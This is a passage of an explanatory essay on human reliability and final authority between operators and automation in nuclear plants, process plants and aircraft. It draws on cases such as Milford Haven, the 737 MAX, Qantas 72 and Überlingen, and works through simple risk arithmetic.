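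The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association uses the same figure for reactors, and IAEA guidance suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the plant. The association counts from the event that begins the accident, while ONR counts from the moment the plant alerts the operators. ONR's rule is stricter on the designer if the alert comes late.

ONR calls the half hour a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. It acknowledges that the figure does not come from a study of how long operators need, and says any such estimate would depend on the event and the plant. The rule therefore protects the plant from a hasty operator as much as it gives the operator time. For the same reason, operators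 should be able to start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but not switch off one that is responding correctly to a continuing demand. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency injection within five minutes because the water level in the pressurizer misled them.

The guide also shows how the half hour enters a calculation. Suppose the plant alerts the operators at time T1, and they need until Tp to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. The safety case may assume that they begin to act at T2, where

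T2 = the later of Tp and (T1 + 30 minutes)

The time at which the operators finish, Tc, must come before T3, the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state. For example, if a hypothetical crew needs 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 to act, the safety case uses a finishing time of 35 minutes, not 17. The rule adds those 18 minutes as a margin in case the 12-minute estimate was too low, but it adds nothing if diagnosis takes 40 minutes.

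The half-hour allowance does not restart when new information arrives, even if a crew discovers after 40 minutes that it has been treating the wrong fault. But the plant's owner must still show that there is enough time for later tasks. ONR also warns that available time is never the only influence on how well operators do, and may not be the main one.

Some actions need less than half an hour. The guide's example is a crane driver, who is already handling the load, has few possible faults to consider and can make the crane safe by stopping it. An owner can argue for a shorter time where the operator is directly involved, gets an unambiguous signal, has little to decide and no conflicting demands, needs only a simple action, has the necessary information and equipment to hand, and gets clear feedback that the action worked. For reactors, the European regulators also want any earlier action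 to have a written procedure that crews regularly practise in a full simulator.

American regulators took up the question in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item B-17* describes existing plants that relied on operators to respond to certain disturbances. At some of these plants, operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from stored water to water recirculated within the plant after a pipe broke. The time they had depended on the size of the break. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), better known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gave designers tests for whether operators would have enough time for such actions. If an action failed the test, designers had to automate it or redesign the system.

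*Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 tests as simple requirements with conservative margins, for use early in the design. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to calculate, validate and track how long manual actions take. This addition is sensible because a fixed interval does not show whether the crew of a particular plant can do the job in that time.

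These rules apply to accidents that somebody has analysed. For severe accidents beyond the design basis, ONR drops the 30-minute expectation and tells inspectors to be very cautious about claims that operators will act early, because operators know such events only from exercises and limited simulations. A combination of failures that nobody foresaw has no calculated margin, though equipment built to run for half an hour without operators may still give the crew some time to understand what has happened.

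### Process safety time

Refineries and chemical plants differ too much for a single figure, so their engineers work out the time for each hazard. Process safety time is the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the dangerous event that will follow if nothing stops it. The operator never has all of this time. Some of it passes before an alarm sounds, and the plant takes a while to react after the operator has acted. The operator can prevent the event only if

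time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act + time for the plant to respond < time from the alarm to the event

In a hypothetical example, a tank will overflow ten minutes after its high-level alarm sounds. The operator takes two minutes to notice the alarm among other work, five to work out where the liquid is coming from and two to start closing the right valve. The flow takes another three minutes to stop. The total is 12 minutes, so the tank overflows even though the operator has made no mistake.

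The designer could set the alarm at a lower level, provided that this gives the operator the missing two minutes and a safety margin. A display that shows which line is feeding the tank would shorten the diagnosis. An automatic shut-off would remove the nine minutes of human work and leave only the three that the plant needs. Telling the operator to hurry is a poor remedy, especially if years of supervising have weakened the skill that a five-minute diagnosis requires.

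The ten minutes are an estimate. At Buncefield the flow into the tank rose by more than 60 per cent without the supervisors' knowledge. A space that takes ten minutes to fill at the lower rate takes about six at the higher one, so an operator who relies on the original figure would overestimate the time available by about four minutes.

### What an operator's response is worth

Even an operator with enough time may fail. Process engineers allow for this with layer of protection analysis, a method the American Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 handbook. They estimate how often a fault will arise, then multiply by the probability that each safeguard will fail when needed. A safeguard counts as a layer only if it works independently of the original fault and the other layers, and if somebody can check that it works.

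By convention, engineers usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm at least one time in ten. They don't count the operator's response as a safeguard if there is too little time to act, or if the alarm depends on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. They may assume that a well-designed automatic trip, which shuts the process down without an operator, will fail at most one time in a hundred.

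In another constructed example, a fault arises 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails one time in ten, and an automatic trip behind the operator fails one time in a hundred. The expected number of accidents a year is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 years. Now suppose that the alarm and the trip take their readings from the same sensor, and that one time in a hundred a fault in this sensor defeats both. That adds

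0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

accidents a year. The total is about 0.0011, or one accident in roughly 900 years. The shared sensor accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk. Better training would hardly help, since an operator who failed only one time in a hundred would bring the total down to just 0.00101. A separate sensor for the trip would do far more.

Crediting an operator who has no time to act has a similar effect. That operator always fails, so the 0.1 in the middle of the first calculation should be 1, and the result is again 0.001. An engineer who overlooks the time limit therefore understates the risk by a factor of ten.

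The arithmetic is useful mainly for comparisons of this kind, because the inputs are round numbers and nobody has measured the "one in ten" figure for a particular operator on a particular night. It is also reliable only if the analyst has noticed every common-mode connection between the layers, such as the shared sensor.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

At the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, the operators had hours to find a fault but could not see it. On a Sunday morning, an electrical storm disturbed the plant and lightning started a fire. Because of the fire, staff shut down most of the refinery, but they kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. About five hours later, the cracker released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and nobody died.

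HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that a control valve was shut when the control system indicated it was open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. There it filled a drum and broke an outlet pipe. The company had also modified the plant without assessing what the change might do.

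The investigators counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds, and only two operators were there to handle them. If each alarm had needed 30 seconds of attention, an invented but modest figure, the two operators sharing the work would have needed more than an hour.

HSE also found that the control-room graphics gave no overview of the process, so having fewer alarms would not by itself have revealed the shut valve. A display comparing the liquid entering and leaving each vessel could have exposed the problem well before the last 11 minutes, and the investigators recommended such comparisons where appropriate. They added that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm from the control system.

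HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running. Shutting it down would have required much less information than finding the fault, because an operator can decide to stop without knowing what is wrong. Many process plants have this advantage over a reactor, whose fuel stays hot after shutdown, and over an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight.

Industry bodies have since published guidelines for how many alarms an operator can handle. EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999, rates a long-term average of one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. Under the same guide, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset should be manageable, and more than 100 is excessive. ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation,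 has similar averages and defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. In the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of 125 per operator every ten minutes, assuming the operators shared them equally.

Much of the remedy is to delete alarms that call for no action, since ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for signals that need a timely response. But a plant can meet a target for its average alarm rate and still overwhelm the operator. An average of one alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, and all 144 could arrive within a single hour. Engineers also cannot tell from alarm rates whether the right alarm will sound. The stuck gauge at Buncefield set off no alarm, so a reviewer looking only at alarm rates would have found no problem.

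### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, attributes the crashes to technical design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

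The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

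The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, reviewed Boeing's analysis of what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. That procedure told pilots, towards its end, to set two cutout switches, which disconnected the motor moving the tail, and then to adjust the tail by hand.

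"Immediately" meant a few seconds. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that Boeing allowed one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. This probably explains why some accounts give four seconds and others, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), give three. Boeing's assumption followed accepted FAA certification standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

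Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, where its engineers moved the tail as MCAS would have but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The pilots in the test saw a trim wheel turning, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. In a real aircraft, the false sensor reading would also set off other warnings, which the test left out. Boeing classed the failure as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The Los Angeles Times reports that the failure therefore did not receive a more rigorous analysis, which could have revealed the problems with the design.

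In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing withheld this from its customers and the FAA. CBS News reported that the test data went back to 2012, that six internal reports mentioned the result, and that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

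Boeing also left MCAS out of the flight manual's description of the aircraft's systems, so pilots were largely unaware that it existed. The company reasoned that pilots did not need to know about it because they would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail whatever the cause. The emergency procedure in the manual dealt with a continuous runaway, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches and started again a few seconds later, so it looked like a different problem. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional indicator.

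### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, the left-hand sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. It did this more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but their last few corrections were too small.

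A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They worked through three checklists, and the captain turned the motor off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. They landed safely. ThePrint reports that they needed three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and halt MCAS, 55 times the assumed four seconds.

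After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had more information in March 2019 than the Lion Air crew had. Their control column also shook and their speed readings conflicted just after take-off. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

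They had found the right procedure, but by then it was hard to carry out. The tail was already holding the nose down, and they had to pull hard on the controls to keep the aircraft level. With the motor disconnected, they could move the tail only by turning a wheel by hand. Aviation Week explains that the force of the air made the wheel hard to turn, so they switched the motor on again. They made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

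The NTSB stresses that its review, which relied on the preliminary accident reports, did not judge the pilots. Indonesia's final report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, also found fault with the airline and crew, but concluded that the assumptions about the crew's response and the repeated activations were incorrect.

### Three assumptions about the same human being

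The three industries employ people with much the same nervous systems and expect very different things of them:

| | Nuclear power | Process plants | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed response time | No help for about 30 minutes (Britain) | Has to fit between the alarm and the accident | About four seconds |
| Assumed reliability | The owner has to analyse it for each action | Fails at least one time in ten | Recognises the failure and responds correctly |
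| What the assumption decides | How much the automatic systems have to do alone | How much protection the operator counts for | How severe the failure is, and so how closely to analyse it |

Some of the difference in time is unavoidable. A pilot flying by hand already has a feel for the controls, and no aircraft designer could promise half an hour in which nobody has to act. People can respond to a familiar, obvious cue in a few seconds, so assuming four seconds would have been reasonable for someone in the position of ONR's crane driver.

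The Lion Air pilots met few of the conditions for that exception. They were directly involved in the task, and the action was simple. But the signal was ambiguous, several warnings competed for their attention, and nobody had told them about MCAS. The feedback also misled them, because each correction worked for a few seconds.

Physics does not explain the difference in reliability. Applying the process industry's figure to aviation shows how much that difference matters. American certification guidance allows a "major" failure roughly once in 100,000 flight hours at most, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Suppose that false activations happen at the highest rate allowed for a major failure and that pilots fail to recover one time in ten, as the process industry's figure implies. The aircraft would then be lost once in a million hours, a thousand times the permitted rate. To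 stay within the limit, pilots could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

One in ten may be too pessimistic for trained pilots facing a failure they know. Two of the three crews that faced this failure lost control, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate. Boeing and the FAA could not have looked up a better number. The NTSB points out that a 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry concluded that no method existed for estimating how likely a crew was to make an error with a particular design.

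The false sensor reading also had the same effect as the shared sensor in the risk sum. It activated MCAS, and it made the control column shake and the airspeed displays disagree, which made MCAS harder to recognise. The pilots were the protection against a false activation, and the fault that caused the activation also made them less reliable. Boeing's simulator test could not detect this dependence because the engineers had left the false reading out of the test.

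The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess pilots' responses with every alert that a failure could produce, and that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about how pilots will respond. It also recommended diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action when many alerts sound together. The tests are practical because the sensor failure and its effects could be foreseen. A diagnostic tool is harder to rely on because its designers have to decide which action is most urgent for each pattern of alerts, and it could recommend the wrong one if failures combine in a way they never considered.

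## Who has the last word when person and machine disagree

A cockpit tool that recommends an action leaves the pilot free to ignore it, whereas the software on the 737 MAX moved the tail whether or not the pilots agreed. The two differ in final authority, which is the power to prevail when person and machine call for different actions. Designers have arranged it in three ways:

- The person can always override the machine. A pilot can disconnect an ordinary autopilot at any time.
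- The machine can always override the person. Some aircraft will not exceed a certain angle however hard the pilot pulls.
- Authority depends on the situation. A fighter's computer may take the controls only when the jet is about to hit the ground.

Authority can come from the engineering or from the rules, and these may conflict. For example, an aircraft may be able to carry out a manoeuvre that the regulations forbid.

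### Billings's principles

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, made the best-known case for leaving the last word with the person. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, assumes that the human operator will continue to bear ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. American regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority so that he or she can meet that responsibility. Billings treats this as an axiom and derives his principles from it:

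1. The human operator must be in command.
2. To command effectively, the operator must be involved.
3. To be involved, the operator must be informed.
4. The operator must be able to monitor the automated systems.
5. Automated systems must therefore be predictable, since a pilot can spot abnormal behaviour only by knowing what is normal.
6. The automated systems must also monitor the operator, because people fail too.
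7. Each must know what the other intends.

Sidney Dekker later worked near Billings at Ohio State University. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings explaining the underlying argument in terms of air traffic controllers. Billings said that we will hold the controller responsible in the end, and that nobody can be responsible for something they don't have full authority over.

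That is an argument about fairness, and it would hold even if pilots made worse decisions than computers. Billings also argues from performance, because aircraft sometimes fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and people can reason by analogy when nothing in their experience quite fits. His examples include the Aloha Airlines 737, which its pilots managed to land despite its torn fuselage.

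A machine can take some of a pilot's authority without imposing any limit. Billings describes devices on propeller aircraft that turn a failed engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag, without first notifying the pilots. In one accident at Los Angeles, the device had already made the bad engine ineffective when the pilots shut down the remaining one.

Billings is attracted to "management by consent", in which the automation pursues goals set by the pilot but needs the pilot's approval before each new phase. The Airbus A320, for instance, will not begin a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot enables it. He warns that approval could become perfunctory, leaving the pilot with formal authority but little involvement.

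### Hard and soft limits

The A320 was the first airliner to put computers between the pilot's stick and all the main control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. The computers can refuse part of what the pilot asks for. In normal operation they prevent the A320 from banking beyond 67 degrees, raising its nose beyond 30 degrees, or flying at so steep an angle to the airflow that it stalls. They also limit the load on the structure to 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g). The bank limit follows roughly from the load limit, because the load in a level turn at bank angle φ is

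load = 1 / cos φ

and at 67 degrees this comes to about 2.56 g.

According to Billings, pilots can exceed these hard limits only by switching off parts of the flight-control computers or by flying below the values at which the protection cuts out. The limits also stop applying when the computers lose reliable data, as happened on Air France 447.

Boeing chose soft limits for its first fly-by-wire airliner, the 777. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force. Billings wrote while the 777 was still being designed, and he used the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 as his example of a soft limit. Its pilots could also override the protection with extra force.

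Airbus sets hard limits so that a pilot in an emergency can use the aircraft's full performance without having to judge where those limits are. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the best climb available, without fear of stalling or breaking the wings. On an unprotected aircraft, the same pilot has to pull hard, but not too hard, when delicate judgement is especially difficult.

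Boeing's reason is that the pilot has final authority over the operation of the aircraft and may need to do something the designers did not expect. Billings gives this view some support. He thinks pilots may, on extremely rare occasions, need to reach or even exceed the structural limits to avoid a collision or cope with a very serious failure. He also observes that hard limits put the designers in ultimate command instead of the pilots.

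Fighter designers had already disagreed about this. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let the pilot exceed the limits, with handling that gradually got worse. The chief test pilot of Mikoyan, which built the MiG, said the softer approach took more effort but improved the combination of aircraft and pilot. Billings doubts that evidence will settle the matter soon, because the emergencies that would test it are so rare.

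One can at least say what the evidence would have to show. Let *w* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is wrong, *M* the harm done when a wrong machine prevails, and *P* the harm done when a wrong pilot prevails. The pilot should have the last word if

*w* × *M* > (1 − *w*) × *P*

Who should have the last word depends on how often each is wrong when they disagree, which may be very different from how often each is wrong overall. A soft limit, which resists the pilot but can be overridden, changes how often the pilot is wrong in a disagreement. A pilot who has drifted into a steep bank by mistake feels the wheel push back and lets go, so those who keep pushing mostly mean to, and are more likely to have a good reason. But people can also persist in an error, as the pilot flying Air France 447 did when he kept pulling back on the stick despite the stall warning.

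### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending out brief spikes of false values, including some for the angle between the wings and the airflow. Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pitched the aircraft down as though it were close to a stall. At least 110 passengers were injured, many of whom had not been wearing seat belts.

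When the aircraft pitched down, the captain pulled back on his stick and reported that it seemed to have no effect at first. Then the aircraft responded and he recovered. The aircraft pitched down twice, according to an interim notice from the ATSB (2009). The crew diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed.

The designers had expected bad data and built a filter against it. When one reading jumped away from the others, the computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* quotes a passage of the final report explaining that the filter could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. A second spike could arrive just as the computers went back to live data. This is a good example of the interactions Perrow had in mind, since a faulty unit and a generally effective filter together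 produced a result that neither would have produced alone.

The dive also shows the weakness of a hard limit. When the protection acts on bad data, a pilot who can see that the aircraft is flying normally cannot immediately override it. With a soft limit, the captain might have stopped the dive sooner by pulling harder, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent the injuries, because the passengers hit the ceiling within moments.

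According to the same passage, this was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Suppose that pilots mistakenly pushed against the limits once in every million of those hours, an invented figure. The machine would then have been wrong in one disagreement out of 29, and the override would be worth having only if a wrong machine did more than 28 times as much harm as a wrong pilot. Nobody died on Qantas 72, whereas a stall or a broken wing can kill everyone on board. On these numbers the hard limit is clearly better, though they leave out every other way the computers might go wrong.

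Airbus kept the hard limits and redesigned the filter. According to the ATSB, all of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the software by November 2009. The change removes this fault but doesn't help a pilot who encounters a different one.

### Two orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If one comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken warning to look out. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order to climb or descend, but the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

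On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles, both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, was handling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, with times in Universal Time.

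| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | Controller starts to give an order to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb". The pilot is already pushing the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend". The pilot starts down about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
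| 21:35:19 | | Crew report a TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between the orders. "It says: climb," said a co-pilot who had no official duties on that flight. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order, which the instructor acknowledged, ended the discussion. The controller also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned to another flight, so he never heard the Boeing's report.

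The crew's decision to follow the controller was less odd than it looks now. His order came first, and they had already begun to carry it out when TCAS issued its "climb" order. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to a "climb" order under recommendations. But it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, so it gave grounds for rejecting either order. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

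The international rules were no clearer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) stated that nothing in its TCAS procedures should stop pilots from exercising "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. BFU concluded that this gave pilots a freedom to decide that the system's design could not allow. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities had advised pilots in a 1998 leaflet to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft.

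TCAS could reverse an order if the other crew did the wrong thing. But the designers had limited reversals, partly because pilots would stop trusting a device that kept changing its orders. One condition was that the aircraft had to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so they never met the condition. The Boeing's crew obeyed promptly, and the gap narrowed when they followed the order to descend faster.

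### Why the device now comes first

After the accident, ICAO changed its procedures. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from a website for pilots, notes that American crews were already following the device rather than the controller before the accident. Later TCAS software can also reverse an advisory when two aircraft descend side by side, as these did.

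The rule puts the device first mainly so that both crews follow the same plan, though the device often has better information too. The controller's radar picture showed the Boeing's descent only at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision, whereas TCAS had been tracking it from the start. Still, the controller's plan would have worked if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, slightly more than the normal vertical separation. The device's plan, with the Tupolev above and the Boeing below, would have worked too. The aircraft collided, killing everyone aboard, because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan and the Boeing's crew followed the device's.

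| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev descends** | Controller's plan: they miss | Collision |
| **Tupolev climbs** | They miss | Device's plan: they miss |

A pilot in this position cannot judge the best manoeuvre without knowing what the other pilot will do, and there is no time to ask. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each crew independently obeys its device with probability *p*, and a crew that disobeys goes the other way. The chance that both go the same way is

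2*p*(1 − *p*)

If nine crews in ten obey, this happens in 18 per cent of encounters. If 99 in a hundred obey, it happens in about 2 per cent. The 10 per cent who disobey may all be intelligent people with plausible reasons, and they still cause nearly all the danger, because the other crew is counting on them. (If everybody disobeyed, the aircraft would miss each other as well, which shows how much of the benefit comes from uniformity.)

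The rule's drawback is that both crews will obey an order based on a false altitude, and a pilot who has correctly spotted the fault is still supposed to follow the order unless doing so endangers the aircraft. American guidance from 2001 let a crew disregard the device if they could definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Such an exception is dangerous when pilots cannot tell how good their judgement is. The Tupolev's crew could see the Boeing's lights, but on a dark night with no visible horizon nobody could have judged its height from them.

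The pilots keep manual control throughout. ICAO removed most of their discretion but did not change the engineering, so the arrangement still depends on people choosing to obey.

### When the pilot cannot act

Hard turns in a fighter can drain the blood from a pilot's head, leaving the pilot unconscious and unable to obey any instruction. A pilot may also become disoriented or fixate on a target and fly a working aircraft into the ground. In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

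*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers gave preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. If the system keeps taking the controls from a pilot who is flying low on purpose, the pilot will come to distrust it and may turn it off. It therefore has to wait until a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. In some cases it will then act too late, and testers have kept adjusting the balance. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes to the predicted flight paths, the recoveries and the height margins, all meant to both widen the protection and reduce the nuisance.

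The system's record is good. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Popular Science describes two saves over Nevada, about six months apart, of pilots who had passed out. In one, the system engaged at about 2,600 feet. The two totals come from organisations that developed or built the system, but it is hard to see what else could have saved an unconscious pilot in a diving single-seat jet.

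The laboratory also says that flying into terrain accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these, which implies that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. This is the developer's projection, and twelve or thirteen rescues are too few to confirm it. Fitting the system to the fleet took time, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died flying into the surface in the last two months of 2014, as the work was starting.

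Civil aircraft have a slower equivalent. Garmin, an American avionics company, makes an emergency system called Autoland for small aircraft. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, announces by radio what it will do, lands and stops the aircraft on the runway. The pilot can take back control by disconnecting it.

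Its first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers landed near Denver. Air traffic control heard an automated message that a pilot was incapacitated, but neither pilot was. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the cabin lost pressure, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and the low pressure automatically triggered the system. In cloud and icing conditions over mountains, the pilots decided to leave it on and watch it, ready to take over if it went wrong.

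The system had thus wrongly inferred that the pilots were incapacitated. This did no harm because a pilot who was able to act could have corrected the error. If Autoland had locked them out, two capable pilots would have been unable to take control. The event therefore supports a limited form of machine takeover, in which the machine may act when a person seems unable to, but a person who is able can take back control. It provides rather little evidence of how the system performs when nobody is fit to watch it.

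Such a system might address part of EASA's concern about a lone pilot who collapses during the cruise. It does not replace the second pilot in catching mistakes, because a pilot who is making a mistake is usually awake and operating the controls.

### Reactor trips and emergency cooling

Reactor designers assign authority according to the action rather than who takes it. A reactor trip drops the control rods and stops the chain reaction. The automatic system can trip the reactor without anyone's permission, and operators can trip it at any time. Neither can prevent the other from stopping the reactor, except that operators may bypass certain automatic trips under set conditions, such as during start-up.

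The plant misses a necessary stop only if the person and the machine both fail, which is rare as long as their failures are independent. The drawback is more unnecessary stops, because a false alarm by either one shuts the plant down and the owner loses the electricity. This is acceptable because stopping the chain reaction is almost always the safe thing to do. There is hardly ever a good reason to overrule a stop, so little is lost by removing the ability to do it.

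Emergency cooling is harder to arrange this way because no single action is safe in nearly all conditions, as dropping the rods is. Too much water and too little are both undesirable, though not equally bad. At Three Mile Island, the crew throttled the injection pumps, and their fear of overfilling the system had some basis. The designers could not simply have locked the pumps on, because someone has to turn them down eventually.

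After the accident, American plants kept the operators' control over the pumps but attached conditions to it. Crews may cut back the injection only after checking several readings, including whether the coolant is comfortably below its boiling point. A high level in the pressurizer is no longer enough. As with the TCAS rule, the operator can still use the switch, but only when a procedure allows it. A designer could also build the conditions into the controls, so that the switch does nothing until they are met. That would have stopped the crew in 1979 from cutting back the injection, but it would also stop a future crew that had correctly realised that the readings were false. The same problem arose with pitch control on Qantas 72.

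An airliner has no equivalent of a reactor trip. Climbing may be right for one aircraft and fatal for another, and an airliner cannot stop in mid-air while the crew decides what to do. This is one reason the dispute about authority has lasted longer in aviation than in nuclear power.

### Testing the argument for human authority

Billings's argument from responsibility is short enough to write out in full:

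- **Responsibility.** The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight.
- **Fairness.** Nobody can be responsible for something over which they lack full authority.
- **Override.** A pilot has full authority only if he or she can overrule every machine on board at every moment.
- **Conclusion.** The pilot must therefore be able to overrule every machine on board at every moment.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Billings does not state the override premise so bluntly, but he needs something like it to get from a general claim about command to an objection to hard limits.

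It is the weakest of the three. "At every moment" is too strong, because an F-16 pilot who has passed out has no authority to lose when the computer pulls up. Überlingen counts against "every machine". Both crews could overrule their devices, and the Boeing's pilots had complete command of their own aircraft. That command did not protect them, because their safety depended on what the Tupolev's crew did with the same freedom. A rule binding both crews to obey their devices would have given each of them *more* control over whether they survived. Pilots also accept instructions from controllers on every flight, and nobody concludes that they are not in command.

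The premise that the operator is responsible is harder to defend for reactors. Under the American rules for self-reliant plants, the safety analysis may not depend on any action by an operator, so the designer is the natural person to answer for a cooling failure. Similarly, if hard limits put designers in ultimate command, as Billings says, one can restore fairness by moving some of the responsibility to the designers without changing the limits. His argument shows that authority and responsibility should match, but not which of them should be changed.

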